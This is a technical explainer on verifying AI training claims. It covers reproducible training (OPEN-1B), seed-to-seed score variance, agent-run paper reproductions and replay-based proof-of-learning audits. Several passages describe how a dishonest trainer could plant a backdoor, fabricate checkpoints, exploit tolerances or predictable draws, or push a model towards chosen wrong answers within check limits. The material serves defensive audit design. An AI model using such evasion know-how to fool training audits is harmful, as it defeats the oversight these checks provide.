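This adds no work for the trainer, but it is slow for the auditor. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, while an H100 at 40 percent utilization needs about a third of a millisecond. At the Apple chip's speed, the multiplications in one training step the size of OPEN-1B's would take about half a year. Badash and colleagues suggest a faster version that runs on GPUs. They have not yet extended the method to attention, convolutions or a complete model, so it can check individual multiplications but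 cannot replay a training step.

### How OPEN-1B gets the same bits everywhere

OPEN-1B goes further than the other two projects by applying bitwise reproducibility to a whole training run on a cluster. The company behind it, Gensyn, wants to create a market where anyone can rent out computers, from data centres to MacBooks, and needs a way to check strangers' work on all of them. Gensyn's software library RepOps returns the same bits on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps as part of a scheme for settling disputes between computing providers.

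RepOps adds the terms of every sum in one fixed order, even where another order would be faster on a given chip. It always multiplies and adds as two separate operations. It replaces subnormal numbers with zero on all hardware because Apple's GPUs do so. It generates random numbers with a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the numbers are the same however many threads share the work.

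Most of the model's matrix multiplications use 8-bit integers. This makes reproducibility easier because integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The software uses 64-bit fixed-point numbers for one part of the attention gradient, which have the same advantage.

The data stream does not depend on the number of chips. The software first arranges all the training text into one sequence of windows, then distributes the windows among the chips. Each window is 4,097 tokens long, with 4,096 tokens of input and one more to serve as the prediction target for the last input token. With R chips, window m goes to the chip whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Changing R changes which chip processes a window but not which training step uses it.

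The chips also communicate in a fixed order. The cluster had six machines with eight H100s each. Within a machine, the chips exchange pieces of their gradients, and each chip adds the pieces it receives in order of chip number. The machines then combine their gradients in pairs. Averages are always computed by multiplying by the reciprocal instead of dividing.

At every step, the software computes a hash of the data, the weights, the optimizer's state and the gradients, but it saves a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. One copy of the weights and the optimizer's state takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving every step would have required about 1.3 petabytes instead of 13 terabytes.

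### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

In the main phase of the run, each of the 48 chips processed six micro-batches of four sequences per step. An auditor with a single device does the work of all 48 chips in turn:

1. It computes the gradients of chip 0's six micro-batches one after another and averages them.
2. It does the same for chips 1 to 7 and adds each result to a running sum in that order. Multiplying the sum by 1/8 gives the first machine's average, g₀.
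3. It repeats this for the other five machines to get g₁ to g₅.
4. It combines the six averages as ((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅), the same pairing that the cluster used, and multiplies by 1/6.
5. It updates the weights with the optimizer, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

The device combines two of the six averages as soon as both are ready and keeps the others on disk, so it never needs to hold more than two in memory at a time. The audit software runs on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple's chips.

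### What exactness cost in OPEN-1B

The run occupied its 48 H100s for 29.5 days in all, and utilization was about 5 percent. Donaghy and colleagues also wrote an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model and compared the speeds:

| Machines (8 H100s each) | PyTorch, tokens per second | OPEN-1B's software, tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 |
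| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 |

On six machines, PyTorch could have trained the model in about four days. The ratio falls as machines are added mainly because the cluster had a slow network, which slowed PyTorch more. On a faster network, the ratio would probably stay closer to 6.8.

These speeds exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, the six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. Donaghy and colleagues computed the hashes on the machines' CPUs and expect to remove most of this delay by using the GPUs instead.

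The model also came out worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the PyTorch version, which used 16-bit arithmetic. It therefore gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The likely cause is the 8-bit arithmetic. Gensyn chose 8 bits to save time, because with 16-bit numbers RepOps runs 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine.

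OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9. Much of that gap arose because OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as many tokens. Exactness contributed to that part of the gap only indirectly, because with faster software Gensyn could have trained on more tokens within the same budget.

### How many audits cover the run?

Eight H100s process 42,100 tokens per second with this software, so one H100 should process about 5,300. Auditing a main-phase step of 4.7 million tokens would take one chip about 15 minutes. The smaller steps at the start of the run would take 10 minutes each, and the larger ones at the end half an hour. Auditing all 80,957 steps would take one H100 about two years and five months.

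Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share this work, each certifying a few steps. However, to check the 57th step after a checkpoint, an auditor must first replay the 56 steps before it or get the intermediate weights from someone who already has. It therefore makes more sense for each volunteer to audit a whole segment, which takes one H100 about 25 hours and costs $37 to $75 at Denain and Wu's rental prices. Covering the whole run would take about 810 of these audits.

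The volunteers would need to coordinate. If each picked a segment at random, many would pick the same ones, and covering all 810 would take about 5,900 audits on average. They would also have to trust each other's reports, although anyone who doubts a report can repeat that segment. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, and an auditor who cannot inspect the software has to trust its arithmetic.

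It is unclear how much of the run outsiders have audited. Donaghy and colleagues give no count, and Gensyn's home page, *machines that predict the future*, listed no progress report among its recent news and research in mid-November 2026. Anyone can audit OPEN-1B, but the audit won't be complete until volunteers have covered every segment.

### Paying for exactness or accepting a tolerance

A tolerance, the amount of difference an auditor accepts, costs the trainer nothing and works with ordinary software. The table shows what the exact methods would add to the cost of a $100 million run if the overheads measured on small models also applied at that scale.

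| Method | Added cost for the trainer | What the auditor needs | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | None | Similar chips and a limit on acceptable differences | Depends on the scheme |
| Determinism | $1.6–8.2 million | The same type of chip and software | Llama 7B on 8 H100s |
| Shared rounding decisions | $20–40 million, plus storage and higher precision | A GPU that differs little from the trainer's, and the log | GPT-2 with 117 million weights |
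| *Hawkeye* | None | Any processor and a lot of time | Single matrix multiplications |
| RepOps | $420–580 million | Almost any modern computer | OPEN-1B on 48 H100s |

The main argument for exact replication is that a tolerance leaves room for cheating. Badash and colleagues object that nobody has shown that small tolerances are safe against someone who deliberately exploits them. Donaghy and colleagues add that even a small tolerance matters because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

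An honest trainer can also fail an exact-match check. If a faulty chip flips one bit during the run, no replay will match that step, even though the trainer followed the recipe. The auditor needs a rule for such cases. One option is to examine the size and location of the difference, which reintroduces a tolerance for a few steps but still requires the rest of the run to match exactly.

For a frontier developer, the choice is mostly between a tolerance and determinism on one type of chip. Few companies would pay five times as much for a run so that outsiders could check it on their own hardware, but several percent more is close to what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider affordable. A regulator can buy a few machines of the trainer's type and replay selected segments exactly, if someone solves the tensor parallelism problem. Reproducibility across hardware makes more sense for small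 public models, whose auditors use whatever computers they have. It would also help with audits many years later, when the original chips are hard to find. A faster version of *Hawkeye* that covered complete models could serve the same purpose without slowing the original training.

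## When does a similar but not identical model confirm a reported result?

Researchers who repeat someone else's training usually train a new model from the published recipe with a different seed and compare its scores with the reported ones, rather than trying to reproduce the original weights. This works on any hardware and needs no checkpoints from the original trainer. But the scores will almost never be equal, so the researchers have to decide whether the gap is due to chance.

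### Luck in the test and luck in the training

One source of luck is the choice of test questions. If a model can answer a share p of all questions of a certain kind, then about 95 percent of the time its score on a test of N such questions will differ from p by no more than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

This is the sampling error. For a model that scores 40 percent on 1,165 questions, it is 2.8 percentage points.

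The auditor needs to know how much the score on a fixed test changes when the model is retrained. The direct way to find out is to train several models that differ only in their seeds. The sampling error is easy to calculate from a single model, but it doesn't quite measure this, because it estimates how much the score depends on the choice of questions. The trainer's and auditor's models are tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores.

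Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-weight language models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. The table shows the models' scores in percent, with the sampling error from the formula above.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | Sampling error | Standard deviation across seeds | Expected range for one more run |
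|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | ±2.8 | 0.87 | 37.6–41.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 70.1 | ±0.9 | 0.12 | 69.8–70.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 11.9 | ±5.0 | 1.75 | 7.7–16.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9 | ±0.7 | 0.49 | 24.7–27.0 |

The last column comes from a standard formula. If n runs have mean m and standard deviation s, and the scores follow a bell curve, one more run of the same recipe should land within

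m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For 95 percent coverage, the factor t is 2.26 with ten runs and 4.30 with three. It is larger with fewer runs because they give a rougher estimate of s.

Suppose a trainer reports 41.5 on ARC-C for this recipe, and the auditor's ten runs average 39.7. The margin is 2.26 × 0.87 × 1.05, or about 2.1 points, so 41.5 is plausible but 43 would not be. If the auditor had trained only three models and found the same spread, the margin would be 4.3 points and 43 would also be plausible. Training hundreds of models would narrow the margin only to about 1.7 points, because the trainer's own run is still subject to chance. On HellaSwag, a gap of 1.8 points would be six times the margin for ten runs.

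An auditor who checks twenty benchmarks this way should expect about one to fall outside its range by chance. A match can also be misleading. These models scored little better than guessing on MMLU's four-option questions, so almost any badly trained model would match them. When Madaan and colleagues scored the models on the probability of each answer's full text instead of its letter, the mean rose to 37.5 and the standard deviation fell to 0.12. With that scoring, an auditor can distinguish a good recipe from a bad one much earlier in training.

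### How much the spread varies

The auditor cannot assume that these margins apply to another recipe. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs of models with 1 billion weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a much smaller spread at 3 billion weights, with three seeds averaging 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that repeating a fine-tuning run changed the score by about twice the sampling error of the 1,000-question test.

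Some runs also go wrong for no obvious reason. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs went much the same way, but two of the ten at the largest size had sudden jumps in their loss and ended up behind the others. An auditor whose only run was one of those two might wrongly reject an honest claim. The jumps would show in the loss curve, so the auditor should compare it with the trainer's. Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict a run's final performance from statistics of its weights, but they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict it reliably.

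A trainer can exploit the same random variation by training ten models and publishing only the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. On ARC-C, that would add 1.3 points to the reported score, even though the score would be accurate for the published model.

Chance affects a reasoning model's test scores as well as its training, because these models usually pick their words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small sets of mathematics problems. Scores for the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. An auditor should therefore average the scores from many rounds of testing before attributing a difference to the training. Repeating the test takes much less computing than another training run.

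Testing a claim that one recipe beats another requires several runs of each. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two cleaned collections of web text by training five 400-million-weight models on each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004. The difference is 5.2 times its standard error, and the worst model from the better collection beat the best model from the other. Five small runs per collection were enough here because the gap was about three times the standard deviation.

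Developers rarely repeat training runs for large models because of the cost. Each of Madaan and colleagues' runs would cost about $9,000 to $19,000 at the rental prices used earlier, but ten repetitions of a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost over $1 billion.

### What happened when AI agents repeated 2,200 papers

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organized an effort to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, to test the papers' claims. Abid reported in August, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, that the agents produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers and that an automated judge graded them.

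The judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51 percent of the papers. It counted 266 papers, or 12 percent, as fully reproduced. In 23 percent, at least one claim was falsified or contested, and for 242 papers independent teams reached conflicting results. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because files were missing or the agents had tested the claim only at a small scale, so a paper without a verified claim isn't necessarily wrong.

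"Reproduced" also covered a wide range of work. Hugging Face's (2026) rules gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification and one for a "toy" test at reduced scale. Agents could replace a paper's commercial model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to the first 750 participants who joined and applied (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). That buys roughly 7 to 13 hours on one H100, so participants without other funds could rerun small experiments but not repeat a run even as small as OPEN-1B's.

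The organizers did not require the statistics described above. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, gives a sample entry in which a measured score of 0.841 is "within noise" of the reported 0.843. Its checklist doesn't require agents to run several seeds to measure that noise.

The verdicts on falsified claims need the same care. Under a post by ProCreations, who finished second in the contest, a commenter counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. The judge, a single AI model, graded each logbook on its own evidence. For one theorem, an agent tested values inside the stated range and found no problem, while another tested the endpoint and found that the theorem failed there. *Falsification logbook*, by procreations, rejected all six claims of a paper on relational reasoning without running any model. One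 claim was a 45 percent drop in performance, but the agent calculated a 35 percent drop from the paper's own figures.

Human review overturned some of the falsifications and confirmed others. Abid reports a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different loss function from its theory, and an evaluation distorted by filler tokens. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting them.

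SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, ran a smaller campaign that spent more on each paper. It examined all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks in 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), and completed 105 reproductions. Only eight of those papers had more than 80 percent of their claims reproduced, and the median paper had about 30 percent. Excluding experiments that SAI did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for raised the median to between 42 and 50 percent. SAI put the median cost of a complete rerun at about $8,900, and the highest at nearly $2.2 million.

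Incomplete code is a common obstacle. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 100 papers from another large conference. Of these, 87 came with code, but only eight had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

### A correction without any retraining

A well-known correction from 2024 required no training at all. Two years earlier, researchers at DeepMind had studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more data. One of their three methods fitted a formula to the losses from many training runs:

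L = 1.6934 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.3392 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.2849

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For the amount of computation DeepMind used to train its model Chinchilla, this formula gives an optimum of about 41 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, close to the optimum from the other two methods.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed 240 data points from a plot in DeepMind's paper and refitted the paper's formula. To measure the uncertainty, they repeatedly drew 240 points at random from the set, allowing repeats, and fitted the formula each time. DeepMind's parameters differed from theirs by far more than chance could explain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the error to problems with the fitting procedure and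 to rounding of the published parameters. The corrected fit agreed with DeepMind's other two methods, and the 2025 paper confirmed DeepMind's overall advice.

The same paper recounts a dispute that arose from unnoticed differences in method. A 2020 study by Kaplan and others had given different advice on the balance between model size and data. Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to how each team counted the computation in the last layer, how long it let the learning rate warm up, and how it tuned the optimizer at each model size. An auditor whose model falls short of the reported result should look for differences of this kind before concluding that the trainer lied.

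### Small models as a stand-in

When a run is too expensive to repeat, the auditor can train a few small models on the declared data and ask whether the reported score is a plausible continuation of the trend. Magnusson and colleagues describe a common way to do this in two steps. The first fits a curve for the loss L as a function of computation C:

L(C) = A ÷ C^α + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the computation of the one before, reach losses of 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8. With E = 1.9, the part above E shrinks by a quarter each time, from 1.6 to 1.2 to 0.9. Two more tenfold increases in computation would bring the loss to about 2.4. The second step converts that loss into a test score, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models.

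Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes and with three seeds each, to test how well small runs predict larger ones. For about 80 percent of dataset pairs, the dataset that produced the better model at 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion, and the smaller models took about 2 percent of the computation. None of eight extrapolation methods predicted the better dataset more accurately for the same computation. Results on simple science questions could be predicted with very little computation, but results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost unpredictable without training at full size.

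*Signal and Noise* (2025) explains much of this variation with the ratio of the spread of scores between datasets to the fluctuation of each model's score over its last few checkpoints. Tests with a high ratio for small models predicted the larger models' ranking better (correlation 0.79). An auditor can use this ratio to choose tests before spending money on training.

A developer choosing data can accept an error rate of one in five, but that is too high for accusing a trainer of fraud. The auditor also has to extrapolate much further, since a run of 10²⁶ operations is more than 100,000 times larger than the largest in *DataDecide*. Some abilities appear suddenly. When Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion weights, its MMLU score stayed near chance until about 800 billion tokens and then jumped. Small models' scores on the standard test would not have predicted this. Instability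 may also appear only at larger sizes. The failures that van der Wal and colleagues saw at 410 million weights did not occur at any of their four smaller sizes.

### Confirming a recipe and confirming a run

A matching score is evidence that the published recipe works, but much weaker evidence that the trainer followed it, because many recipes, including newer and cheaper ones, lead to the same score.

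Comparing individual answers is not enough to confirm a reported result, because the auditor's model can disagree with the trainer's on many questions even if the trainer was honest. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models trained with the same recipe chose the same answers, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5.

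Retraining can expose a trainer who secretly added test questions to the data, because the auditor's model, trained without them, should score lower. But the added questions have to raise the score by more than the margin allowed for random variation between runs. On ARC-C, with ten runs by the auditor, that margin is 2.1 points, or about 24 questions. A trainer whose model would otherwise have scored 39.7 could have it memorize the answers to 20 questions it would have missed and still pass. Test questions in the declared dataset raise both scores, so the auditor has to search the data for them. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged doesn't affect the score.

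To learn about a particular run, an auditor has to examine the records or files it produced. One paper that SAI checked described a method that trained only 0.77 percent of a model's weights, but according to 机器之心, 6.31 percent had been trained in the released checkpoint. Someone who followed the paper's description and matched its score would not have noticed the discrepancy. For the same reason, Liu and Sharma have the trainer record evidence during the original run instead of asking others to reproduce it.

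## How much of a run must be repeated to catch a false claim?

An auditor who has a run's checkpoints can replay a few of the segments between them instead of the whole run. A small sample will probably include a false segment if the trainer falsified a tenth of the run, but probably won't if it falsified one segment in a thousand. The auditor has to decide how many segments to replay, how to choose them and how large a mismatch to accept.

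### Proof of learning, step by step

Most later designs build on the 2021 proof-of-learning scheme of Jia and colleagues, which works like this:

1. During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. It encrypts this record so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and publishes it.
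2. The auditor checks the starting weights and measures how far the weights moved in each segment.
3. In each epoch (one full pass through the training data), the auditor picks the segments with the largest movements.
4. For each of these, the auditor checks the hashes of the data, loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps and compares the result with the recorded end. If the distance between them exceeds the tolerance, the auditor rejects the record.

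Jia and colleagues chose the segments where the weights changed most because honest training usually proceeds in small updates. A forger who strings together unrelated checkpoints has to include an unusually large jump between them.

They tested the idea on two small image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps. They measured error as a fraction of the distance between two models trained independently with the same method. Repeating the whole ResNet-20 run from its starting weights gave an error of 0.955 because of numerical noise, so the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Repeating single steps gave errors of at most about 0.001. Repeating one epoch at a time, from the once-per-epoch checkpoints that many trainers keep anyway, still gave errors well below 1.

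The test of the starting weights was also sensitive. At least one layer no longer looked like a fresh random draw after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50. The models were barely better than guessing by then, so a thief could not pass off a useful stolen model as randomly chosen starting weights.

Replaying a small share of a run's steps can reveal most of the dataset if the run has many epochs. An auditor who replays a share r of the steps in each of E epochs sees about 1 − (1 − r)^E of the dataset. Replaying 1 percent of the steps in each of 200 epochs reveals about 87 percent of it. For a language model trained on each document only once, replaying 1 percent of the steps would reveal only about 1 percent.

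### How close is close enough?

A fixed tolerance causes trouble late in a run, when the learning rate is low and the weights barely move. Suppose the auditor accepts a distance of 1 and an honest late segment moves the weights by only 0.5. A trainer could skip that segment, record the same checkpoint twice and pass. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, avoid this by dividing the error by the segment's own movement:

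e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ ÷ ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the starting checkpoint, w′ is the final checkpoint the trainer recorded, ŵ is the final checkpoint the auditor reached, and the bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. If the replay moves the weights by 10 and ends 0.02 away from the recorded checkpoint, e is 0.002. If the trainer did no training and recorded the starting checkpoint as the final one, e is exactly 1, however little the replay moves the weights.

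The tolerance has to lie between these values. Nguyen and colleagues set it by training a model honestly, replaying segments of that run and multiplying the largest error by ten. The resulting tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across these calibration runs for a small image classifier whose calculations varied from run to run on the GPU. In tests on the classifier, the replay check rejected about 3 percent of honest runs. It also accepted a segment in which the trainer had computed 35 of the 50 steps and made up the rest, because the error was 0.58 and the tolerance in that test was 0.65.

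Raising the tolerance would have prevented some of the false alarms, but more partly fabricated segments would have passed. Only reducing the noise lowers both error rates, which is the practical reason to use deterministic computation on the trainer's type of chip.

### The odds of catching a false segment

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, the auditor replays k segments chosen at random, and every false segment fails when replayed. Each draw misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is about

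1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 replays catch the trainer about 95 percent of the time. The total number of segments hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300. If a fraction f of the segments is false, 95 percent detection takes about 3 ÷ f replays, which is about 30 when a tenth are false and 3,000 when a thousandth are.

The formula is slightly pessimistic because it allows the same segment to come up twice. *ReplayAudit* gives the exact version for draws without repetition. With N segments, of which m are false, the chance of detection is

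1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments out of N. For 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5 percent if one step is false, 23 percent if five are and 41 percent if ten are.

When only one segment is false, the exact formula reduces to k ÷ N, the share of the run that the auditor replays. An auditor who replays 10 of 1,000 segments has a 1 percent chance of finding the false one. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to replay 950 segments, almost the whole run.

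Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with experiments on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Their dishonest trainer stopped early and filled the rest of the record with copies of its last real checkpoint. The auditor replayed ten segments of 50 steps each.

| Share of the run fabricated | Pass rate predicted by the formula (at most) | Pass rate measured |
|---|---|---|
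| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent came from the image classifier and mostly resulted from unlucky random draws. Trainers who flipped the signs of some gradients or corrupted some training labels never passed, because they had altered every step, so every replay failed.

The researchers also tried to catch fabricated runs without replay, by training a detector on statistics from an honest run, such as the loss and gradient size at each step. The detector could not distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones, because the forger had copied its statistics from genuine training. The ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor had to train a reference model to build the detector and set the tolerance. An auditor who could replay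 training exactly would not need a reference run.

Replaying more segments also raises the chance of rejecting an honest run. If noise makes one honest segment in 1,000 fail, an auditor who replays 300 segments and rejects the run after any failure has a 26 percent chance of rejecting an honest one. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the failure rate must be below about one honest segment in 30,000. Few experiments are large enough to demonstrate such a low rate, so an auditor who relies on a tolerance should treat one failed replay as a reason to investigate, for example by repeating the segment on the trainer's type of chip.

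### Fewer replayed steps, more checkpoints

The number of replays determines the odds, but the length of the segments determines what each replay costs. Shorter segments make the audit cheaper and require more checkpoints. For Llama 3.1 405B, with 810 gigabytes of weights per checkpoint or 4.9 terabytes with the optimizer's state, the figures would be:

| Segments in the run | Cost of 300 replays, as a share of the run | Storage, weights alone | Storage, full checkpoints |
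|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 810 terabytes | 4.9 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 3% | 8.1 petabytes | 49 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 81 petabytes | 490 petabytes |

At the rental prices used earlier, replaying 300 segments would cost $12 million to $24 million if the run were divided into 1,000 segments, and $120,000 to $240,000 if it were divided into 100,000. But with 100,000 segments, the trainer would have to save a full checkpoint every 59 seconds for 68 days.

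Shorter segments also help only if the falsehood is continuous. Suppose ten false steps are scattered through a run of 100,000 steps. If the run has 1,000 segments of 100 steps, the false steps affect up to ten segments, or 1 percent, and replaying 300 segments will very probably catch one. If every step is its own segment, only 0.01 percent of the segments are false, and 300 replays have a 3 percent chance of catching one. The second audit takes a hundredth of the compute because it checks a hundredth as many steps.

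*OVIG* shows that shorter segments also require more hashing, loading and storage. It models a fine-tuning run of a million steps in which a committee of five auditors replays 5 percent of the segments. With segments of 2,000 steps, the checks add 14.3 percent to the cost of training. With segments of one step, training and checks together cost more than 16 times as much as training alone, because the trainer must hash a million checkpoints and the auditors must load and authenticate 50,000 pairs of them. The longer segments also reduce the stored records from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes.

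A trainer can avoid keeping every checkpoint if the auditor draws segments during the run. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the trainer commits to the checkpoints of one epoch, then learns which segments the auditor wants and deletes the checkpoints for the rest. This would have cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their small tests. If Llama's trainer did the same after every 1,000 of its 100,000 segments, it would hold about 4.9 petabytes at a time, plus the checkpoints for segments already drawn, instead of 490 petabytes.

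Nguyen and colleagues point out a weakness in this approach. If the trainer knows that the auditor will draw only ten segments, it can cheat without being caught after the tenth draw. The auditor can prevent this by giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that the trainer can't use earlier draws to predict later ones.

### Why the draw has to come last

All these odds assume the trainer cannot predict which segments the auditor will replay. A trainer who knows the ten segments in advance can compute those honestly and fabricate the other 990. The trainer therefore has to commit to the complete record, or at least the part under examination, before anyone draws the segments.

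Computing the draw from the record's own hash is not enough, because the trainer could change a harmless detail, such as a comment in the settings file, to get a new hash and a new draw. If 1 percent of the segments are false and the auditor replays 300, about one draw in twenty misses every false segment. The trainer would need about twenty attempts on average to find such a draw, and each attempt takes almost no computation.

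The auditor should therefore choose which steps to repeat using a random number generated after the record is final. *ReplayAudit* specifies drand, a public service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. The auditor takes the first value published after the trainer seals the record, combines it with the record's hash and uses the result to select the steps. Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the auditor cannot secretly favour a trainer. Nguyen and colleagues propose using the hash of the next block on a blockchain instead. Both proposals are still designs. The *ReplayAudit* prototype generated its random numbers locally, and Nguyen and colleagues' experiments fixed the draws at the start of each run.

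Sealing the record and drawing segments at random are necessary but not sufficient. Later researchers showed that the 2021 scheme can accept fabricated records that take less computation to make than honest training. A sound scheme must also check that each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended, that the first starts from legitimate weights and that the last ends in the published model. If it allows some tolerance, someone has to test whether trainers can exploit it.

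### Looking where something seems wrong

An auditor might improve the odds of catching a false claim by replaying suspicious steps first. *ReplayAudit* ranks the steps by how sharply the reported loss changed and how unusual the update's size was. The auditor draws part of its sample from the top of this list and the rest from the whole run.

How well the ranking works depends on the cheat. In tests on a language model with 7 billion weights, the top of the list contained 9 of 15 steps in which the trainer had used the wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, with samples large enough for a 90 percent chance of hitting a false step, the ranking shortened the audit by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with wrong learning rates. When the top of the list contained none of five skipped updates, the audit took 38 percent longer than a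 purely random one.

The researchers knew which steps were false when they chose these sample sizes, but a real auditor would not. The trainer also supplies the numbers used for the ranking and can smooth them before sealing the record. Therefore, only random draws from the whole run give the auditor guaranteed odds of catching false steps.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

The distance between two sets of weights is a single number, so it can hide a small, deliberate change to a few weights. *OVIG* looks for such changes in the gradients. After replaying an interval, the auditor computes the gradient twice on the same batch, once at its own final weights and once at the weights the trainer recorded. It then takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight and sorts these differences by size. The trainer passes only if the whole distribution of differences stays within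 limits.

To set the limits, someone trains the model honestly for a short time, replays the steps on different GPUs, records the largest difference at each point in the distribution and multiplies it by three. The researchers used ten GPU models, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and tested parts of a 4-billion-weight language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator.

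They then altered 200 of 1,000 intervals in each test. The simulated trainer left out a tenth of a batch, reused an old gradient, computed in 16 bits instead of 32, or changed the input data. The check rejected all 200 altered intervals and none of the unaltered ones. Changing a single token in Qwen3-4B's input raised the gradient differences to a geometric mean of about 700 times the limit.

In a harder test, the trainer knew the limits and added a second gradient, as large as the check allowed, that pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers. Without any check, the trainer changed 86 of 100 chosen answers in Qwen3-4B. Under a check on weight distance, it changed none with one-step intervals but all of them with 2,000-step intervals. In the image classifier, it changed 60 percent under the same check, even with one-step intervals. Under the gradient check, it changed none in any of these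 tests.

This is good evidence that weight distance is a poor test over long segments. It is weaker evidence that gradient limits are safe in general, because the researchers designed both the check and the attack and did not test attacks on the optimizer's state. The limits also depend on the data. Limits measured on mathematics problems rejected 1.1 percent of honest intervals on general instructions. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would reject an honest trainer about a quarter of the time.

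The perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals that the auditors replay. In the modelled million-step run, replaying 5 percent of the intervals, or 25 out of 500, would catch a single false interval 5 percent of the time and at least one of ten false intervals about 40 percent of the time. *OVIG* makes up for the low odds with a deposit, which the trainer loses if a replay fails. By its calculation, the deposit for this run would have to be about $490 if the auditors replay 5 percent of the intervals and about $2,400 if they replay 1 percent. That may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but a backdoor could be worth far more to the trainer than the deposit.

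### A fingerprint for every step

Liu and Sharma replay about 1 percent of the steps but record a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. Their software quickly computes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with only a few columns and hashing the much smaller result. The fingerprint after one step must match the one before the next, so a trainer cannot easily swap the weights between steps. A trainer could still change the weights without changing the fingerprint, but only by altering many of them at once.

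The fingerprints do not show whether the trainer used the declared data within a step. To check this, the software picks steps at random once their data are fixed and replays them immediately on the trainer's own machine. The trainer therefore does not have to store thousands of checkpoints, but everyone else has to trust the software. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify its behaviour. This is a strong assumption, because the trainer controls the whole computer.

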